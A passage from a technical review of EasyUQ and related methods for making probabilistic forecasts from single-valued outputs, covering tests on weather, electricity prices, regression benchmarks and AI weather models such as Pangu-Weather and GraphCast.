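| Conformal prediction on HRES | 0.731 | 1.123 | 0.850 | 1.031 | 1.100 |
| EasyUQ on HRES | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 0.876 | 1.001 |
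| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.856 | 0.981 |

On temperature, even a simple method should improve substantially on HRES alone. If the errors of a point forecast are normal with constant spread, replacing the point with that normal distribution lowers the expected CRPS by a factor of √2, or 29%. At three days, EasyUQ lowered the CRPS by 26% and the simple normal distribution lowered it by 25%. Temperature errors are close to normal and their spread varies little with the forecast, so EasyUQ's flexibility gives it no advantage over the fixed shape of conformal prediction.

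The ensemble scored 5% better than EasyUQ at three days and 11% better at five, probably because its spread can differ between days with the same HRES output.

Rainfall is different because its distribution changes shape with the forecast. When HRES predicts 0.38 millimetres, a dry day is quite likely and the plausible range is narrow. When it predicts 11.93 millimetres, as it did for 21 February 2016, the range is much wider. That day, 17 millimetres fell. EasyUQ estimates both distributions from the archive. Conformal prediction applies the same errors to both forecasts, and censoring removes the negative amounts without correcting the width. As a result, its CRPS was 16% higher than EasyUQ's at a lead time of one day.

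In the Frankfurt test, EasyUQ outperformed the raw ensemble one and two days ahead, but Walz and colleagues attribute this largely to the mismatch between grid boxes and rain gauges described above. The test also compared EasyUQ with a conformal method whose fixed shape is poorly suited to rainfall. Walz and colleagues discuss a more adaptive method, Mondrian conformal prediction, but did not test it. It sorts past cases into bins by model output and uses only the errors from the matching bin. The gap between EasyUQ and the conformal method therefore measures how much the fixed shape worsens the forecasts, and a more adaptive conformal method might have closed much of it.

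### Neural networks

EasyUQ can be added to a finished neural network in the same way as to HRES. Walz and colleagues also built Smooth EasyUQ into the training process, by treating the kernel and bandwidth as two more settings to tune:

1. Split the data into 72% for training, 18% for validation and 10% for testing.
2. For each candidate setting of the network, train it and fit EasyUQ to its outputs on the training cases. Choose the kernel and bandwidth that give the best logarithmic score on the validation cases.
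3. Keep the network setting with the best validation score, together with its kernel and bandwidth.
4. Retrain the network and refit EasyUQ on the training and validation cases combined, then score the forecasts on the test cases.

Walz and colleagues tested this on ten regression datasets, ranging from 308 cases (Yacht) to 515,345 (Year), mostly with 20 random splits each. The benchmark dates from 2015, and its networks have only one or two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units. The competitors are not recent either. MC dropout dates from 2016, deep ensembles from 2017 and the Laplace method from 2018, though the tests used a 2021 software version of the Laplace method. That method treats the trained weights as approximately normally distributed around their fitted values. The comparison also included smoothed conformal prediction and a normal distribution of constant width.

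Each dataset was tested with three network set-ups: one hidden layer trained for 40 passes through the data, one layer trained for 400, and two layers trained for 4,000. Deep ensembles were tested only in the first set-up, and MC dropout only in the other two. Smooth EasyUQ had the best or joint best logarithmic score in 24 of the 30 comparisons. When all methods and set-ups were compared together, including four methods that don't use neural networks, it was best or joint best on eight of the ten datasets. MC dropout scored best on Boston, and Gaussian process regression scored best on Yacht.

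The count of 24 somewhat overstates the method's performance. In three datasets the outcome takes few distinct values: 6 in Wine, 51 in Naval and 89 in Year. The logarithmic score rewards high density at the outcome, so a forecast made of narrow bell curves centred on exactly those values can score extremely well without being more accurate in any useful sense. Smooth EasyUQ produces such forecasts by construction, and most of its competitors can't. On Naval with 40 passes, it had a much better logarithmic score than deep ensembles (−6.51 against −5.36), but its CRPS was about a third worse. Without these three datasets, Smooth EasyUQ was still best or joint best in 17 of 21 comparisons on the logarithmic score and 15 of 21 on the CRPS, which is a strong result for a method that uses only one number per case.

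EasyUQ's clearest failure was on the Boston dataset, which has 506 cases. With the two-layer network, basic EasyUQ had a mean CRPS of 2.07, compared with 1.45 for MC dropout and 1.70 for conformal prediction. This is probably because EasyUQ was fitted to the network's outputs on its training cases. A network that passes 4,000 times through about 455 cases can nearly memorise them. Its training errors are then much smaller than its errors on new cases, so EasyUQ's distributions are too narrow.

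The other scores fit this explanation. As training got longer, basic EasyUQ worsened from 1.69 to 1.75 to 2.07 on Boston, while MC dropout improved from 1.56 to 1.45. The normal distribution of constant width ended with an infinite logarithmic score. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by setting aside cases to measure errors. Smooth EasyUQ mostly avoids it too, with a score of 1.66, presumably because its bandwidth comes from validation cases. Walz and colleagues cite a theorem that IDR remains consistent when the model has learned from the same data, but this is a large-sample result under regularity conditions and gives little assurance with 455 cases. For small datasets, it seems safer to fit EasyUQ on cases that were not used to train the network.

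### Guarantees for new cases

EasyUQ's calibration is proved only for the training cases, while conformal prediction has a coverage guarantee for new ones. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the archived cases and the new case is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the old ones, so a range that holds 90% of past errors will hold the new one about 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require isotonicity or normally distributed errors. But it is an average over all cases, so a method can satisfy it while covering too many outcomes on dry days and too few on wet days. It also no longer holds if the relation between output and outcome changes over time.

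No method can issue a single forecast that is guaranteed to be exactly calibrated for new cases. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, explain why in the simpler case of forecasting a mean. Even the least informative calibrated forecast, the overall mean of the outcome, cannot be determined exactly from finite data. A method can, however, guarantee a range that contains a calibrated forecast.

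Conformal IDR produces such a range for whole distributions. Ziegel (2024) presented the idea at a conference on conformal prediction in *(Conformal) Isotonic Distributional Regression*, and she and four co-authors developed it in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*. If the outcome of the new case were known, one could add the case to the archive and refit IDR, which is calibrated on its training cases. Under exchangeability, the new case is like a random pick from those cases, so its fitted CDF would be calibrated. Since the outcome is unknown, conformal IDR considers every possible value and keeps the lowest and highest fitted probability at each threshold. Two fits are enough, one with an outcome below all past ones and one with an outcome above them.

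In the four-case example with a new case at *x* = 2.5 and a threshold of 3, the indicators are 1, 0, ?, 1, 1, where the question mark is the new case's unknown indicator. If the new outcome is at most 3, the indicator is 1 and PAV gives 3/4. If the outcome is above 3, the indicator is 0 and PAV gives 1/2. The band at this threshold therefore runs from 1/2 to 3/4, and ordinary IDR gives 2/3.

Conformal IDR gives safer intervals and a warning when data are scarce. It does not improve the single distribution that a user would issue, because the ordinary IDR forecast generally lies inside the band. The interval from the 5% quantile of the upper CDF to the 95% quantile of the lower one covers a new outcome with probability at least 90%. The band widens where similar cases are rare and can span from 0 to 1 at the edges of the archive, where ordinary IDR is least reliable.

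Ziegel and her co-authors proved that the expected thickness is at most 14*n*^(−1/6). The band therefore closes as *n* grows, but the bound drops below 1 only when *n* exceeds 7.5 million, so it is uninformative for archives of ordinary size. But when they forecast how long patients would stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, the thickness was usually close to zero, and it reached 1 in only 54 of 77,312 test cases.

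The same study found a contrast between hospital stays and temperature similar to the one between rainfall and temperature. For hospital stays, the fixed-shape conformal method had the right coverage overall, but its intervals covered too many outcomes when the predicted stay was short and too few when it was long. Conformal IDR had roughly the right coverage throughout, as did conformalized quantile regression, which estimates intervals of varying width and then corrects them on held-out cases. The two methods also had almost identical interval scores. For daily temperatures at 35 European stations, the fixed-shape method and conformal IDR performed about equally well.

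### Electricity prices

Electricity markets are a harder setting because the behavior of prices can change within weeks. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024), in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, applied IDR, conformal prediction and quantile regression to price forecasts for Germany and Spain from mid-2019 through 2023. They refitted all three methods every day on windows of only 28 to 182 days, far less data than in the weather tests. IDR had the most uneven results, with the lowest CRPS of the three in both countries in 2023, when prices were calmer, but the highest in Germany in 2022, during the energy crisis. Even so, it contributed most to an average of the three forecasts, which outperformed each of them over the whole period. In a follow-up on German prices, *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty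 quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) call IDR's earlier performance "rather disappointing" and write that conformal prediction had outperformed it. This is too harsh, since IDR had the lower CRPS in six of the eight earlier comparisons with conformal prediction. Their criticism of its extremes is better founded. With a 364-day window, IDR had the worst score of seven methods for 98% intervals, because each of its limits depends on only three or four past prices. Their alternative keeps the isotonicity assumption but makes each quantile a linear function of the point forecasts with non-negative weights. It scored 0.781 on those intervals, compared with 1.180 for IDR, although IDR still had the best CRPS of all seven methods in 2023.

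## Use on AI weather models

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have caught up with physics-based models such as HRES. Many, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, produce a single number for each place, variable and lead time, as HRES does. EasyUQ can turn that number into a probability forecast. It can also put forecasts from AI and physics-based models into the same form for comparison.

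### Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ

*Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (Bülte, Horat and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of getting probabilities out of Pangu-Weather. Three run the model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, which come from random noise at every grid point, ECMWF's own ensemble, or scaled differences between two past states of the atmosphere. The other two, EasyUQ and a distributional regression network (DRN), work on the finished forecast. The DRN is a small neural network that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. It also uses the location and Pangu-Weather's forecasts of other variables.

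Pangu-Weather was trained on data from 1979–2017 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Bülte and colleagues fitted EasyUQ and the DRN on 2018–2021 and tested all methods on 2022, so, unlike on the Boston dataset, EasyUQ did not learn from artificially small training errors. The test covered Europe at lead times of up to 186 hours and used ERA5 as the truth. The table gives the mean CRPS for temperature at 2 metres and the west–east wind component at 10 metres.

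| Forecast | Temperature (K): 6–48 h / 48–120 h / from 120 h | Wind (m/s): 6–48 h / 48–120 h / from 120 h |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.57 / 0.75 / 1.05 | 0.54 / 0.96 / 1.54 |
| Pangu-Weather, random noise | 0.60 / 0.96 / 1.51 | 0.71 / 1.39 / 2.31 |
| Pangu-Weather, ECMWF starting conditions | 0.83 / 1.22 / 1.57 | 0.78 / 1.54 / 2.09 |
| Pangu-Weather, differences of past states | 0.50 / 0.74 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 / 1.59 |
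| Pangu-Weather, EasyUQ | 0.43 / 0.69 / 1.13 | 0.53 / 1.05 / 1.70 |
| Pangu-Weather, DRN | 0.41 / 0.67 / 1.10 | 0.51 / 1.03 / 1.68 |

In the first two days, EasyUQ scored 25% better than the ensemble on temperature and about the same on wind. Beyond five days it was worse on both. The DRN scored slightly better than EasyUQ throughout, but the gap was smaller than Bülte and colleagues had expected from earlier work, perhaps because they gave the DRN few extra variables.

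The comparison probably overstates the lead over the ensemble on temperature. EasyUQ corrects systematic errors, and Bülte and colleagues did not apply a similar correction to the ensemble. The gains were largest over land and persisted longest over mountains, where a difference in terrain height between two grids is enough to cause a constant error. Pangu-Weather also started from ERA5, the same dataset used to evaluate the forecasts, while the ensemble started from ECMWF's operational analysis, its real-time estimate of the atmosphere.

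Results from a single test year could also be affected by chance. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) reanalysed the temperature forecasts with confidence bands that hold for all 31 lead times at once. They resampled the daily scores in blocks of 12 days because errors on neighbouring days are related. Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ had the best score averaged over all lead times. It was significantly better than the ensemble at lead times up to about 100 hours, and the ensemble was significantly better beyond about 150 hours. Besides EasyUQ and the ensemble, the reanalysis included only a random noise method, so it does not show that EasyUQ outperforms the DRN.

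### Rainfall in northern tropical Africa

Physics-based models are weak at forecasting tropical rain, much of which falls from storms too small for their grids, so a simple data-driven method has a better chance there than with European temperature. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation* (2024), Walz, Knippertz and colleagues, including Gneiting, trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, on maps of the previous three days' rainfall and of atmospheric variables such as humidity. The network predicted one rainfall amount per grid box for the next day, and EasyUQ converted this into a distribution. They tested the forecasts against satellite estimates of rainfall from 2011 to 2019, retraining each year on all earlier data.

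In the main monsoon season, the raw ECMWF ensemble was mostly no better than climatology, a forecast made from past rainfall in the same month. The network with EasyUQ outperformed every purely physics-based or statistical competitor in all seasons, and its CRPS was up to 30% better than climatology's, depending on the location. Walz and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to the same data as the network, which risks poor calibration, but the forecasts were well calibrated at the one location they examined in detail, near Niamey, Niger.

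HRES with EasyUQ also outperformed the statistically corrected ensemble. Walz and colleagues conclude that running an ensemble adds no value for forecasts at individual sites in this region. That conclusion seems too strong, because HRES with EasyUQ had five more years of training data than the corrected ensemble.

Gneiting and his co-authors tried three ways of combining the network with HRES. Feeding the HRES forecast into the network did not help, and neither did fitting IDR with both outputs as predictors. Averaging the two EasyUQ distributions with equal weights improved the forecasts slightly, and somewhat more for rainfall amounts than for the chance of rain. They argue that such hybrids can benefit from both physical knowledge and the flexibility of learned models. Their results modestly support this view, but only for a mixture with HRES, since they did not try mixing in the full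 ensemble.

### A fair measure for single forecasts

Most comparisons of AI and physics-based models use the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between output and outcome. This measure favours AI models because they are usually trained to minimise squared error, whereas physics-based models are not.

The 2007 simulation described above, in which the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, can illustrate the problem. Suppose an AI model and a physics-based model are both given μ. The AI model outputs μ itself, since the mean minimises squared error. The physics-based model outputs one realistic outcome, which is another draw from the same normal distribution. The RMSE is 1.00 for the AI model and 1.41 for the physics-based one, although both have the same information about the atmosphere.

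Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed to fit EasyUQ to each model's output on the evaluation data themselves and to compare the resulting scores. The potential CRPS is

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat F_i,y_i),$$

where the distributions *F̂*ᵢ are the EasyUQ fit. The baseline is a forecast that always issues the distribution of all *n* outcomes. Its score PC⁽⁰⁾ is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of outcomes, divided by *n*², and the skill score PCS is the relative improvement on it:

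$$\mathrm{PC}^{(0)}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}|y_i-y_j|,\qquad \mathrm{PCS}=\frac{\mathrm{PC}^{(0)}-\mathrm{PC}}{\mathrm{PC}^{(0)}}.$$

For the four cases with *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and *y* = 1, 4, 2, 3, PC is 7/24, or 0.292, as found earlier. The absolute differences between outcomes add up to 10 over the six pairs, so PC⁽⁰⁾ is 10/16, or 0.625. The skill is (0.625 − 0.292)/0.625, or 0.533.

PC is in the same unit as the outcome. It is zero only if the outcome never falls as the output rises and cases with equal outputs have equal outcomes. It never exceeds PC⁽⁰⁾, so the skill lies between 0 and 1. Most importantly, PC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the output, because EasyUQ uses the output only to order the cases.

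Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this by scoring four outputs that contain the same information on different scales. They took 10,000 cases from the smooth gamma simulation that Henzi and colleagues had used to test IDR. The pinball loss in the table is for 90% quantiles.

| Output | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
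| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile of the outcome | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each classical measure has a different winner, while PC is 3.516 for all four. The true distribution had the same score in the earlier simulation.

PC corrects for differences of scale but not for noise. In the example where both models use μ, ample data would give a PC of 0.56 for the AI model and 0.69 for the physics-based one, because the physics-based model's random draw ranks the days less reliably than the AI model's mean. The physics-based model's disadvantage shrinks from 41% to 22%. A single physics-based run resembles a random draw mainly at long lead times, so PC may still favour AI models there.

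### Results on WeatherBench 2

Gneiting and colleagues applied PC to WeatherBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark from the EasyUQ temperature test. It contains forecasts for 2020 on a 1.5-degree grid, started twice a day. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on air pressure at sea level, temperature at 2 metres and wind speed at 10 metres, at lead times from one to ten days.

The three models are most directly comparable when they all start from ECMWF's operational analysis and that analysis also serves as the truth. In this comparison, GraphCast was best for every variable at every lead time. Pangu-Weather generally outperformed HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. In the European study, however, Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ had its largest lead over the ECMWF ensemble on temperature. Much of that lead therefore probably came from EasyUQ's corrections and the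 use of ERA5 as the truth, and less from the AI model.

Starting conditions can change how the models rank. ERA5 uses observations made up to several hours after the start of the forecast, which real-time forecasters don't have. When the AI models started from ERA5 and HRES started from the operational analysis, the temperature ranking depended on whether ERA5 or the operational analysis was used as the truth. At many grid points the differences were not statistically significant.

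Fitting EasyUQ on the evaluation data makes PC too optimistic as an estimate of what a forecaster could achieve. Even a useless output usually scores slightly better than climatology, because PAV fits some of the noise. But a real ensemble contains information that a single number lacks, which tends to make PC too pessimistic. Gneiting and colleagues expected the two effects to roughly cancel, and for HRES they did. Across grid points and lead times, HRES's PC was close to the mean CRPS of the actual ECMWF ensemble, with correlations near 1. It was slightly too low at one day and too high at seven and ten days.

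This agreement is useful but somewhat fortunate, since it depends on two unrelated errors balancing at about 730 cases per grid point. A longer evaluation period would reduce the noise-fitting but would not add the missing information. In the out-of-sample test on upper-air temperature described above, the ensemble outperformed EasyUQ applied to HRES. The optimism from noise-fitting matters less when PC is used only to rank models, because every model gets the same flexible fit.

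PC also treats each place, variable and lead time separately, so a model could score well while producing physically impossible weather maps, for example with winds that do not fit the pressure field. Gneiting and colleagues recommend using other measures alongside PC where this matters.

### Extreme weather

A good average score is weak evidence that a model forecasts storms and heatwaves well. Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred rewards a model for predicting extremes all the time, because its false alarms never count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

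Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, avoid it by keeping every day and restricting the thresholds over which the CRPS adds up squared gaps. For values above *t*,

$$\mathrm{PC}_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(\hat F_i(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y_i\le z\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

By universality, the ordinary EasyUQ fit is also optimal for this score, for any fixed threshold *t*. In the four-case example with *t* = 3, only thresholds between 3 and 4 contribute to the score. The fitted probabilities there are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the indicators are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 0.167, compared with 0.188 for climatology. The skill is 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the whole distribution, because the highest outcome followed an output of just 2.

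The test again used WeatherBench 2, with 702 start times in 2020 and 29,040 grid points. Biegert and colleagues added 24-hour rainfall as a variable and FuXi, an AI model that chains three networks trained for different lead times. They used ERA5 as the truth and took the thresholds for each grid point from its 1979–2019 data. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi was best in 28.2% of all combinations of grid point, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. For monthly records, both highs and lows, GraphCast outperformed HRES on every variable at every lead time.

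The results for records are weakly supported because only 34% of grid points had a monthly heat record in 2020, and in-sample fitting gives very favorable scores when events are this rare. If a grid point has only one day above a fixed threshold *t* and the model's output was highest on that day, PAV merges nothing above *t* and the model gets a perfect score. If the output was second highest on that day, the model's penalty is about half that of climatology. The comparison at a grid point can therefore depend on how the model ranks a few days. Biegert and colleagues checked Pangu-Weather and HRES out-of-sample, with EasyUQ fitted on 2018–2019. The ranking largely held at the 99th percentile, but the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample scores generally grew as the threshold became more extreme.

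An out-of-sample check is impossible in principle for records because EasyUQ gives no probability to values beyond its archive. If the archive is part of the data that define the record, the forecast probability of a new record is zero for every model, so all models get the same score.

Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2026, finding that HRES forecasts record-breaking weather better than AI models do. They scored the raw outputs on the occasions when records were broken. Biegert and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difference between a forecast's literal value and what one can infer from it. A model trained on squared error tends towards the mean, so it may predict 37 °C before a day that reaches 41 °C. If 37 °C is among the model's highest outputs, a forecaster who knows this can still issue a warning. PC gives full credit for this information, even though someone who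 takes the number literally would get no warning.

A follow-up test on record heat, cold and wind in 2022 supports this explanation. The AI models predicted records less often than HRES, so their errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. Scoring only the days with records favoured HRES. Under the weighted PC, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The warning by Zhang and colleagues therefore still holds for raw output. The case for using AI models to forecast extremes depends on correcting their output, and EasyUQ alone cannot do this for new records.

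### AI models with their own ensembles

Some newer AI models produce ensembles themselves. Google DeepMind's GenCast starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible future state of the atmosphere. DeepMind's FGN (Functional Generative Network) randomly perturbs its own parameters and is trained to minimise the CRPS.

Gneiting and colleagues designed PC for single-valued output and see less need for it with probabilistic models. They argue that proper scoring rules all reward sharpness subject to calibration, which is also the aim of physics-based ensembles. Training on one such rule and testing on another is therefore much less of a problem than with single-valued output. Even there, they regard PC as a second choice, because they consider announcing the error measure in advance "principally superior" wherever all competitors can adapt to it.

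Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether AI ensembles make EasyUQ unnecessary as a forecasting method. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, they tested GraphCast, GenCast, FGN and the ECMWF ensemble on African rainfall against three satellite-based datasets. They fitted EasyUQ to all four models and scored it on years held out from the fit, which removes the in-sample advantage of PC. GraphCast, which produces a single forecast, scored almost the same as FGN. Both had a median improvement of about 5% over the ECMWF ensemble, counting only places where the difference was statistically significant. At longer lead times, FGN was significantly better than the ECMWF ensemble over a larger area than GraphCast was.

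Nath and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to the mean of each ensemble and discarded its spread, so the near-tie understates what an ensemble can offer. They used the mean because it worked better than using all the members, which suggests that the spread added little for rainfall at single points, at least in the way they used it. For extremes, Biegert and colleagues compared GraphCast's weighted PC with the score of the actual GenCast ensemble. The two were strongly correlated, and GraphCast's was slightly lower, but only GraphCast benefited from a fit to the test data.

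AI ensembles have weakened the case for EasyUQ most at long lead times and for forecasts that span several places, such as the total rainfall over a river basin. A single AI forecast with EasyUQ remains competitive for predicting the chance of rain at one location a few days ahead, and it requires one model run instead of the dozens an ensemble needs.
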